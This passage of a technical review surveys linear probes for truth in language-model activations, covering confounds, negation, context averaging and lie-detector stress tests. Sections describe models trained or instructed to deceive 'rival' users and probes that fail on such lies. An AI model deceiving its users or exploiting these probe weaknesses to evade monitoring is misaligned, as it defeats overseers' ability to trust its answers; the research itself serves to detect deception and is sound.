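The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 every time, so the confidence term on the right requires one of the probabilities to be low. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. For a new question, the probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋ is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so for testing, Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

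Across five models and ten datasets, the average accuracy with the special loss was 71.2%. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. The first principal component of the normalised pair differences reached 70.1% without the special loss, so most of the performance seems to come from the pairs and the normalisation.

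### When the context interacts with the concept

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question has the property, and does the reverse when it doesn't. This probe has zero loss, although it ignores the correct answer.

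Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, including some on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, because the proof doesn't show that a linear probe can do this or that training would find such a probe. They made each pair by labelling a film review "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other, then added the same randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both versions. The first principal component separated the pairs by this word, and its accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Contrast-consistent search also separated the pairs by this word in many runs, depending on the probe's starting values.

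This may seem to contradict the algebra, since both versions contain the same word and subtraction should cancel it. But it cancels only if the word has the same effect on both activations. The label "positive" may change the activation at "Banana" differently from the activation at "Shed". If h is +1 for one word and −1 for the other, the normalised difference becomes:

2(ys + hq)

Here q is the interaction between the word and the label. An unsupervised method tends to find whichever of s and q is longer.

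In a more realistic experiment, the prompt stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The unsupervised methods found her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The interaction has a natural meaning here, which is whether the label matches Alice's opinion.

Labels solve this particular problem. If we multiply each difference by y and average the results, we get 2s plus 2q times the average of yh, and the average of yh is close to zero if the words are random. Without labels, we could normalise the banana pairs and the shed pairs separately, since hq is constant within each group. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) generalises this by clustering the activations and normalising each cluster separately. But if the direction of truth depends on the context, the interaction is d(c), and pairs from that context can't remove it even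 with labels.

### What averaging over contexts cancels

Suppose each context c gives a vector s + d(c), where the shared part s has length 1 and the context-specific part d(c) has length 2. Suppose also that the context-specific parts are at right angles to s and to each other, which is roughly true of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each vector then has length √5, and any two have a dot product of 1, so their cosine is only 1/5.

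Yet the vectors all contain the same s. In an average over n contexts, s keeps its length, while the context-specific parts shrink to a combined length of 2/√n. The cosine between the average and s is therefore:

1/√(1 + 4/n)

This is 0.45 for one context, 0.71 for four and 0.89 for sixteen. It increases with the number of independent contexts, not the number of pairs. A thousand pairs from one template all contain the same d(c), so their average is no closer to s than n = 1 allows. But context-specific parts that point in opposite directions, as in the model of affirmative and negated sentences, cancel after only two contexts.

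If every context's vector also contains a bias b, the average is s + b plus a remainder that shrinks with more contexts, so averaging doesn't remove b. Such a bias could arise if the positive text in each pair is longer, or if a language model wrote all the positive texts and people wrote all the negative ones. In the table, b has length 1 and is at right angles to the other parts. "Agreement" is the cosine between two averages, each over n different contexts.

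| Contexts in each average | Cosine with s, no bias | Agreement, no bias | Cosine with s, with bias | Agreement, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The bias b makes the averages agree more while keeping them at least 45 degrees from s. High agreement shows that there are enough data, but the direction can still be wrong. By the convention of the additive model, b would count as part of s because it is the same in every context under study, so separating the two requires a context without the bias.

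### Pooling examples or averaging directions

A researcher with data from several contexts can calculate one vector per context and average them, or pool all the examples and take a single difference of means. The results are the same if every context has the same number of examples and the same balance of labels. Otherwise, let w₁(c) be the share of all true examples that come from context c, and w₀(c) the share of all false examples. The pooled difference is:

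2s + Σ(w₁(c) + w₀(c)) d(c) + Σ(w₁(c) − w₀(c)) m(c)

The last sum is the effect of unequal label balance. Suppose the data contain 80 true and 20 false sentences about cities, and 20 true and 80 false sentences about animals. The pooled difference then contains 0.6 times the difference between the two topics' average activations. If the topic averages are 10 apart and the truth part, 2s, has length 2, the topic part has length 6, three times the length of the truth part. The average of per-context vectors contains no topic part.

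Unequal context sizes matter even if the labels are balanced. With 900 pairs about cities and 100 about animals, pooling gives the cities nine times as much weight. In the worked example without bias, the cosine with s would then be 0.48, hardly better than with one context, compared with 0.58 for equal weights. But a vector from a very small context is noisy, so it may be better to give such contexts less weight or leave them out.

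Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) encountered the topic problem in *CG-Probes*, where they looked for directions for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity in search queries from a Czech cancer centre's website. They used vectors from embedding models, which represent a whole query, instead of activations at one layer. For the two kinds of urgency, they had a language model rewrite harmless queries as urgent ones on the same topic. This provided partners for 79% of the most medically urgent queries and 54% of the most psychologically urgent ones. The sensitive queries had no partners, and most were compared with the overall average of the non-sensitive queries.

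The topic explained 81% of the variance in the resulting sensitivity score, but only 12% and 22% of the variance in the medical and psychological urgency scores, respectively. The sensitivity score also agreed less with clinicians' grades, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 and 0.81 for the urgency scores. The last sum in the formula predicts this pattern, but this isn't a clean test of pairing because sensitivity depends on the topic by definition. When matching is impossible, researchers can also try to project out a known topic direction.

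Řeháček and colleagues took two other precautions that are useful more generally. They assigned each cluster of topics entirely to training, validation or test data, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising topics from its training. They also instructed the model to keep the original query's length and register, warning that differences in length, register or generation style could accumulate in the average. The medical urgency probe did about equally well on real and synthetic queries (0.65 and 0.63), so it probably didn't depend much on the style of the synthetic ones.

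### Agreement between vectors from different prompts

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for making steering vectors, on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The prompts differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five examples of it. Cosine similarities between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet vectors from every prompt type increased the target behaviour on average, and no type was consistently best. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the others.

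The additive model can explain this, since adding either of two vectors with a cosine of 0.2 may add the same amount of s. But the context-specific parts probably affect behaviour too. The effects of different prompt types on individual questions were much less closely related, and some were negatively correlated. Steering also moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction. Testing the average of the seven vectors would help show how much of the effect comes from s.

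The result also weakens an argument by Zou and colleagues. They found truth directions from three small sets of examples, and these directions gave accuracies of 57%, 61% and 61% on TruthfulQA, averaged over three Llama 2 models. They took the similar accuracies as evidence that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth. But very different directions can perform similarly.

For pairs that differed only in the answer, the agreement between individual differences predicted how well a behaviour could be steered. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. In the worked example, the ratio is √5 ≈ 2.2. At a ratio of 4, the parts that vary between pairs are almost four times as long as the shared part.

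High agreement was less informative when it came from an instruction. With an instruction and no answer in the prompt, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviours, but they did not steer better. One likely reason is that the instructions' wording recurred across pairs and acted as a common bias, which increases agreement without bringing the vector closer to s.

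Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on a much larger scale in *From Stories to Features*. They had two language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, in five languages and ten genres. Each concept story and its opposite began from the same set-up. The vector was the difference between the mean activations for the concept stories and for their opposites, with activations averaged over each story after its first 50 tokens.

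| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | not given | 0.994–0.995 |

A vector can therefore classify well long before its direction is stable. The averaging calculation fits these figures fairly well. A cosine of 0.43 at 8 stories implies that the part that varies between stories is about 3.3 times as long as the stable part. This ratio predicts a cosine of 0.92 at 128 stories and 0.98 at 500. The measured value at 500 is slightly higher, so the two halves of the data may not be fully independent.

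Agreement between halves can't rule out a bias common to all the stories, such as the way language models write about honesty. So Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or generator at a time, and the median AUROC on the omitted stories was at least 0.993. They also found at least one real example of every concept among the highest-scoring passages from chats and web pages. This is evidence that the vectors don't only reflect quirks of the synthetic stories, but it doesn't show how many real examples they missed.

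The story vectors were also much less sensitive to the prompt than the steering vectors for the 36 behaviours. In Qwen3-8B, presenting the same stories in five formats gave vectors with cosines mostly between 0.92 and 0.97. One reason may be that Scherbakov and colleagues always averaged activations over the story's own tokens. The steering study used the activation from a single token, sometimes the answer and sometimes the token just before it.

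### Matching activations when there are no natural pairs

Some datasets have no natural pairs. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, compared responses to biomedical questions with responses to general instructions. For each token's activation in the biomedical responses, they found the activation in the general responses with the highest cosine similarity and subtracted it. An activation reflects both the token and its context, so matching similar tokens should leave mainly the difference in context. They searched within small batches to keep a few general activations from being the closest match for almost everything.

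Matching activations by similarity changes the average difference, unlike shuffling the partners in existing pairs, because one general activation can be matched to several biomedical ones and others may never be used. This gives more weight to the negative examples that most resemble the positive ones, which can reduce differences in wording between the groups. But the similarity includes the concept itself, so matching also favours negative examples that already lie towards the positive side, which may shrink the part of the difference that reflects the concept.

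Hiramatsu and colleagues looked for several directions, rather than one, in the matched differences. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference as a sum of a few directions from a learned set. In unsafe and safe responses, they found that the ordinary difference of means contained parts related to refusing requests as well as to unsafe content. Removing the refusal parts changed how steering affected the model, so the "unsafe" vector had been adding more than one concept.

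## Choosing training data that separates the concept from its confounds

Subtracting and averaging can't remove a feature that accompanies the concept in every training example. Removing it requires examples in which one is present without the other. For the concept of truth, negated statements are the best-known source of such examples, but they separate truth from only some of its confounds.

### When a feature drops out of a direction

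Suppose every activation contains a × g, where g is the direction of a confound and a is +1 or −1. The difference of means then contains g times a factor, which is the average of a among true statements minus its average among false ones. If a always matches the truth label (+1 for true, −1 for false), this factor is 2. If a doesn't match the label in a fraction r of the examples in each class, the factor is 2(1 − 2r), which is zero only when r is one half. The factor is the same whether the mismatches are scattered at random or all come from a second dataset in which a is always the opposite of the label.

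Logistic regression needs fewer counterexamples than the difference of means. Let the truth direction be (1, 0) and the confound's direction g be (0, 1), with no noise. If the confound a always matches the label, true statements are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so the difference of means and the maximum-margin direction both point along (1, 1). If 10% of each class are mismatched, the difference of means moves only to (1, 0.8). But the mismatched statements, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), lie on the old boundary, so the maximum-margin direction becomes (1, 0). Real activations are noisy, and a penalty on the length of the weights pulls the probe back towards the difference of means. A handful of counterexamples therefore probably won't be enough.

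Marks and Tegmark apply this idea to whole datasets. They consider two sets of true and false statements, D and D′, and two features. The feature f⁺ correlates with truth in both sets, while f⁻ correlates positively with truth in D and negatively in D′. For example, D could be the city sentences, D′ their negations, f⁺ truth and f⁻ close association. True and false statements then separate along f⁺ + f⁻ in D and along f⁺ − f⁻ in D′. Training on both sets together should cancel f⁻, even when D′ only adds "not" to the statements in D.

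The features f⁺ and f⁻ correspond to s and d in the additive model. The two separating directions therefore roughly agree if f⁺ is much longer than f⁻, are roughly opposite if f⁻ is much longer, and are perpendicular if the lengths are equal. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating the city sentences and their negations were opposite in early layers, about perpendicular around layer 12, and aligned in later layers. Poulis and colleagues' probes changed with depth in a similar way.

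Model size had a similar effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated true from false in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both separated true from false in the same direction. So reversed examples matter most in small models and early layers, where f⁻ tends to be the longer feature.

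### Marks and Tegmark's datasets and probes

Marks and Tegmark, who built their datasets in 2023 for the LLaMA-2 models, removed some confounds within each dataset as well as between datasets. For every city, they wrote one true and one false sentence. They sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true sentences, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be true unusually often. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translation statements by hand and deleted ambiguous words. When joining two city statements with "and", they made each part true independently with probability 1/√2 (about 71%), so that about half of the joined statements were true.

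The number comparisons still contained the word-based shortcut that Garg found. Adding "x is smaller than y" statements to the "x is larger than y" statements removes most of it.

Negation also reverses the relationship between truth and probability, more strongly for the Spanish translations than for the city sentences. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and log probability is 0.95 for the translations and −0.89 for their negations. Probability therefore largely stops predicting the label when the training data includes both statements and their negations.

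Marks and Tegmark tested the probability explanation directly with a dataset called "likely". It contains 10,000 passages of nonfactual text written by an earlier model, LLaMA-13B, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. If truth probes read only probability, then probes trained on this dataset should do just as well. They did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tend to be improbable. (Their directions were surprisingly effective for steering, however.)

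The main experiment compared probes trained on one kind of statement with probes also trained on its opposite. Adding the opposites improved average accuracy on the other datasets. For the city sentences, most of the gain came from better results on negated Spanish translations, so the improvement could be partly specific to the word "not". The number comparisons are stronger evidence because adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also improved transfer, even though these statements contain no negation and look nothing like most of the test statements. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on both number templates labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whether Marks and Tegmark used the difference of means, logistic regression or contrast-consistent search.

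One exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, where the difference of means performed poorly when trained on the city sentences and their negations, although it performed well with the number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this, and the flipping-correlation argument doesn't either. The two sets of city sentences are the same size, so the association part should have cancelled.

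### More datasets or more examples

Researchers can also combine many existing datasets and hope that their confounds differ. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, 2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, such as sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and fact checking. Each example was a correct or incorrect answer or statement. They trained linear probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on the eight datasets from the other three tasks (short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion). The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) instead of whole activations.

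The table shows the accuracy for Llama-2-7b-chat, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Eight datasets | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | Eight datasets | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | Eight datasets | 71.4% | 69.5% |
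| All datasets, including the test dataset | Eight datasets | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The probes trained only on TruthfulQA lost more than 26 points of accuracy on the other datasets and did worse than asking the model whether each answer was correct, which scored 63.3%. Training on the 41 datasets recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and also beat asking the model with some examples in the prompt, which scored 64.8%. With the difference of means, accuracy was 73.9% in Llama-2-13b-chat and 77.1% in Mistral-7B.

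TruthfulQA probably makes training a probe on a single dataset look worse than it is, because its false answers are often popular misconceptions. The best single-dataset probe in the LessWrong comparison transferred much better.

Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, but using 10 examples from each dataset worked about as well as using up to 800. About 410 examples from 41 sources were therefore far more useful than thousands from one source would have been, which agrees with the earlier calculation for averaging over contexts.

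Some of the training data resembled the test data, even though the two were divided by task. The training tasks included versions of two test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with the short answers rewritten as full sentences. GPT-4 also wrote the false answers for several training datasets and for four of the eight test datasets, so a probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4's false answers. However, the difference of means averaged 69.4% on those four test datasets and 71.5% on the other four, which came with their own wrong answers, so recognising GPT-4's writing can't explain most of the transfer.

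Including the test dataset in training improved logistic regression by almost 8 points but the difference of means by only 2. Even with 41 other datasets, something specific to each new one remained to be learned, and logistic regression was better able to use it. (In Ying and colleagues' experiments too, training on all types of truth together gave good results on every type.)

### When two labels agree on every training example

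Adding more datasets doesn't help if a confound matches the truth label in all of them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this problem with a simple game. The system prompt tells the model that a secret flag is 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by reading which letter comes next.

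Jayabahu trained some models to play this way with rewards and instructed others to do so, then used a logistic regression probe to predict the flag's true value from the activation just before the answer. With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be detecting either one, and more ally trials would not show which. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

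The ambiguity has an exact consequence. Let t be the true value and p the prescribed answer.

1. On ally trials, p = t. Fitting a probe to predict p uses the same activations and labels as fitting one to predict t, so it gives the same probe.
2. On rival trials, p = 1 − t. The trials with t = 1 are exactly those with p = 0.
3. The AUROC for t is the probability that a random trial with t = 1 scores above a random trial with t = 0, counting ties as half.
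4. The AUROC for p is the probability of the reverse, so the two AUROCs add up to 1.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, so a score far below chance is not evidence that the model has stopped representing the truth.

Fitting on both ally and rival trials distinguishes t from p, because they disagree on half of the examples. The table compares the two kinds of probe at the final layer on the same new rival trials.

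| Model | Why it deceives rivals | False answers to rivals | AUROC, fitted on allies | AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instructions | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gives every rival the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
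| Mistral-7B | Gives every rival the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row is an average over three training runs. The last two models also received rewards, but they learned to give rivals one fixed answer, which is false about half the time. Probes fitted on ally data did not reverse in these two models, so coinciding labels make a reversal possible but not inevitable.

The probe fitted on both ally and rival trials can't be combining the prescribed answer with whether the user is a rival, because the true value equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of those two features can reproduce that pattern. It also isn't just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, since the cosine between the two probes' directions was between 0.53 and 0.59 in four reward-trained models.

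But the comparison changes more than the relationship between the labels. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had 700 training examples instead of about 350, including labelled rival trials. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The result shows that the true value can still be read linearly, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

Another limitation is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore wrote a version in which the model must infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. This suggests that the probe was not reading a copied token. But no model reliably deceived rivals in this version,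 so consistent deception, a reversed probe and a recoverable truth have appeared together only when the prompt gives the answer.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had already described the same ambiguity in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". A probe trained on Alice's examples could learn either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to say. Probes at middle layers usually gave the correct answer in Bob's examples too, while those at later layers were less predictable. Jayabahu's reversed probes follow this pattern, since the ally-fitted probes for the first four models in the table also reached 1.000 at earlier layers. Using a middle layer may therefore avoid some of the problem when no examples of deception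 are available.

### Frozen and refitted probes

The same ambiguity can make a change of prompt seem to change how a model represents truth. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions for deceiving rivals. Jayabahu fitted a probe on the ally trials of one instruction, the reference, and froze it, then compared it with a new probe fitted on the ally trials of each of the other 14.

Most of the variation in the refitted probes' AUROCs on rival trials came from the direction each fit happened to produce, not from a loss of information about the truth. The refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, both probes were right on every new ally trial, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that some instructions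 reverse the model's representation of truth.

A frozen probe isn't always better, though. Jayabahu fitted a direction on both allies and rivals with a stated flag, then applied it to the inferred flag in a reward-trained Gemma model. The frozen direction's AUROC fell to 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether the same direction still works in a new context, while a refitted probe tests whether any direction does. Reporting both makes it easier to tell a change in the activations from a change in the probe.

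### Confounds that nobody has listed

Jayabahu's remedy needs labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found an easier way to separate truth from obedience. They instruct the model to answer "No" to every question, ask "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?", and supply both possible answers themselves. The true answer, "Yes", then disobeys the instruction, while the false answer, "No", follows it.

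The initial probe, in Llama 3.3 70B, was trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements and their negations. Its AUROC was 1.000 in a game that rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer always more probable than the true one. This is the result one would expect if the negations had removed probability as a confound. But the AUROC was 0.105 in another test, where the instructions asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". Adding the forced-opposite questions to the training data raised it to 1.000, even when these questions covered only the original two topics.

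That perfect score is expected, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove this confound. A better sign is that the same addition also helped when the model played characters who deny basic facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. When true and false answers both followed the character's prompt, the AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976 in Llama 3.3 70B. In Gemma 4 31B, the full version of the probe, which also used chemical symbols, scored 0.988, compared with 0.215 for the probe without forced-opposite questions.

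Reading the training examples might not have revealed the confound. Another version of the probe, fitted to bare statements with no instruction to obey or disobey, did even worse on the brackets test, with an AUROC of 0.070. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest may lead them to represent dishonesty as a kind of disobedience. The correlation may therefore come from the model's training rather than from the statements used to fit the probe.

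Varied data can break correlations that nobody has thought of, since datasets from different sources are unlikely to share all their quirks. But they can still share some. In Liu and colleagues' collection, whenever a prompt contains a question, the correct answer is also the requested one, so even all 41 training datasets together can't separate whether an answer is true from whether it is the one requested.

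Good transfer doesn't rule out a shared confound either. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) compared the correctness of a model's answers with the model's own judgement of them. These usually agree, so Lu looked for right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. Lu tested four models with up to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and questions about films, fitting a difference-of-means direction to the correctness labels in one domain and testing it on the disagreements in the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

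Lu then balanced the training data by calculating the difference between right and wrong answers separately for endorsed and rejected answers, and averaging the two. The resulting direction still ranked the disagreements in the wrong order in the other domain, while the corresponding direction for the model's own judgement transferred in every case. So removing a confound from a direction doesn't guarantee that the remaining direction is shared across contexts. In these cases there may have been little for the method to find, because a model that is confidently wrong may not represent its error. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by using only statements that their models were very likely to understand.

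A probe can also pass a test for every confound on a researcher's list and still fail. One of the earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues examined reads the activation at the model's reply to "Did you lie?", a question that follows its original answer. In Gemma 4 31B, this probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 on their tests for probability, for obedience and for the beliefs of a character the model is playing. When they placed true and false answers after prompts for characters who deny basic facts, the AUROC fell to 0.171. They infer that there are other confounds still to be found, and warn that these might make their own probe fail too.

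## Separating truth from negation

Training on both affirmative and negated statements can cancel the part of a truth direction that reverses under negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is universal* estimates that part as a separate direction, alongside one that distinguishes true from false statements whether or not they are negated.

### A general direction and one that reverses

As before, let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The model is:

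activation = m(topic) + y × s + y × n × d + noise

This is the additive model with polarity as the context. True and false statements differ by 2(s + d) if they are affirmative and by 2(s − d) if they are negated. Suppose s is (1, 0), d is (0, 1), and the topic average and the noise are zero. The four possible sentences about Toronto then have these activations and scores:

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0, 1) |
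|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Toronto is in Japan (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Toronto is not in Japan (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Toronto is not in Canada (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the affirmative sentences points along (1, 1). It scores both negated sentences 0, so on noisy negated data it would do no better than chance. As in the earlier example with s and d at right angles, the probe would rank negated sentences backwards if d were longer than s, and would transfer to them if d were shorter.

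The negated sentences separate along (1, −1). Averaging (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives the general direction, (1, 0), which ranks all four sentences correctly.

In the last column, the score is positive for both sentences that mention Canada and negative for both that mention Japan, so d encodes whether the sentence would be true without the "not". This resembles Marks and Tegmark's "close association".

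Whether a sentence contains "not" is a third property, which neither s nor d marks, and it can have its own direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports directions for all three properties in a Llama 2 model. On city sentences not used for fitting, one direction separated true from false, another separated sentences by whether the unnegated version was true, and a third separated affirmative from negated. The three directions were at right angles to each other.

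### Estimating the directions

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of each statement, at one layer. The training statements cover six topics, such as cities, and include affirmative and negated versions.
2. Subtract each topic's average activation from the activations of all the statements on that topic. This removes m(topic).
3. Find the s and d that minimise the total squared distance between the centred activations and y × s + y × n × d.
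4. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones. Its weights give the negation direction, q.
5. Calculate each activation's dot product with s and with q, and train a second logistic regression to predict truth from these two numbers.

For LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues used layer 12. They chose the layer where the average true and false activations were farthest from the overall average, relative to how much activations varied within each class.

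The third step has a simple solution if the four types of statement are equally common. Let Δ₊ be the difference of means for affirmative statements and Δ₋ the one for negated statements:

s = (Δ₊ + Δ₋)/4

d = (Δ₊ − Δ₋)/4

In the Toronto example, Δ₊ is (2, 2) and Δ₋ is (2, −2), which gives s = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With balanced data, s has the same direction as the ordinary difference of means over all the statements.

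Fitting s and d together is more useful when the data contain unequal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. In the earlier example, where three quarters of the sentences were affirmative, the pooled difference of means pointed along (1, 1) and ranked false negated sentences above true ones. The joint fit recovers (1, 0), apart from sampling error, as long as half the statements within each polarity are true.

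The least-squares fit also has no penalty to choose, which is why *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses the general direction. The paper's logistic regression probes had a training accuracy of at least 98% with every penalty tested, but the features a probe used depended on the penalty, so the main analysis excludes these probes. The paper also omits the last two steps and classifies statements by the sign of their projection onto s.

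Another variant, from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), centres by subtracting one overall average instead of an average for each topic. This should make little difference if every topic has the same share of true statements. If the shares differ, part of the difference between topics ends up in s, as in the earlier example of mostly true city sentences and mostly false animal sentences.

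Negated statements may lie further along s than affirmative ones, whether they are true or false. For example, if affirmative statements score 1 when true and −1 when false, a shift of 3 gives negated statements scores of 4 when true and 2 when false. Any cut-off that accepts the true affirmative statements then also accepts the false negated ones. The final classifier can correct for this shift by using a statement's position along the negation direction q.

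This correction only covers shifts that occur in the training data. A new kind of text may move every activation along s, which preserves the ranking but puts the cut-off in the wrong place. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, avoid this by centring the activations separately for every topic and every format. They point out that this isn't possible with a single new input, which has no group to average over.

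### Results on new topics and on lies

In 2024, Bürger and colleagues tested the classifier on topics they had left out of training, and it distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. They found both directions in models from different families, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. The general direction also carried over reasonably well to types of statement absent from the training data, and to statements that ended with an exclamation mark instead of a full stop.

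A harder test applied the classifiers, which had been trained only on simple statements, to 52 scenarios in which the model itself produces a lie after reading some background.

| Method | Accuracy on the scenarios |
|---|---|
| General direction and negation direction | 95% ± 2 |
| Logistic regression | 79% ± 8 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 73% ± 12 |

*Truth is universal* reports different accuracies for the new method in different versions of the work: 93.8% ± 1.5 in the slides, 94% in the final abstract, and 82% in the poster abstract, where it reports an 11% improvement over a previous approach. With 52 scenarios, a single error changes the accuracy by almost 2 points.

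The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from modelling polarity. Logistic regression can also learn from negated statements, and with enough of them it need not rely on d. But it fits thousands of weights to whatever separates the training examples, while the new method reduces each activation to two numbers before training its final classifier. Fitting fewer weights could explain both the higher accuracy and the smaller spread.

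The lies in this test came at the end of the text. When Ichmoukhamedov and Martens placed the lie earlier in a longer conversation, the same classifier transferred poorly.

### How the balance changes between layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer, but the relative size of s and d depends on the layer. In 2026, Poulis and colleagues estimated both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and calculated the fraction of truth-related variance each explained.

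| Layer | General direction (s) | Direction that reverses (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.1 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger | smaller, and falling |

If these fractions are proportional to the squared lengths of s and d, then d is about twice as long as s at layer 7. The additive model predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will rank negated statements backwards at layer 7, perform at chance on them at layer 12, and transfer to them at later layers. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on affirmative city sentences roughly followed this pattern.

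The two directions are equal at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed in a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. They add that the ratio used to choose the layer peaks at different layers for different tasks, so it can't identify a single best layer for all tasks.

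They also conclude that probes at early layers mainly capture polarity. This is slightly misleading, because d separates "Toronto" with "Canada" from "Toronto" with "Japan", not affirmative sentences from negated ones. A more natural reading is that the model first retrieves whether the city and the country belong together, and later combines this with the "not" to get the truth value. An affirmative sentence is true exactly when the city and the country belong together, so an early probe can be almost perfect on affirmative sentences before the model has computed whether the whole sentence is true.

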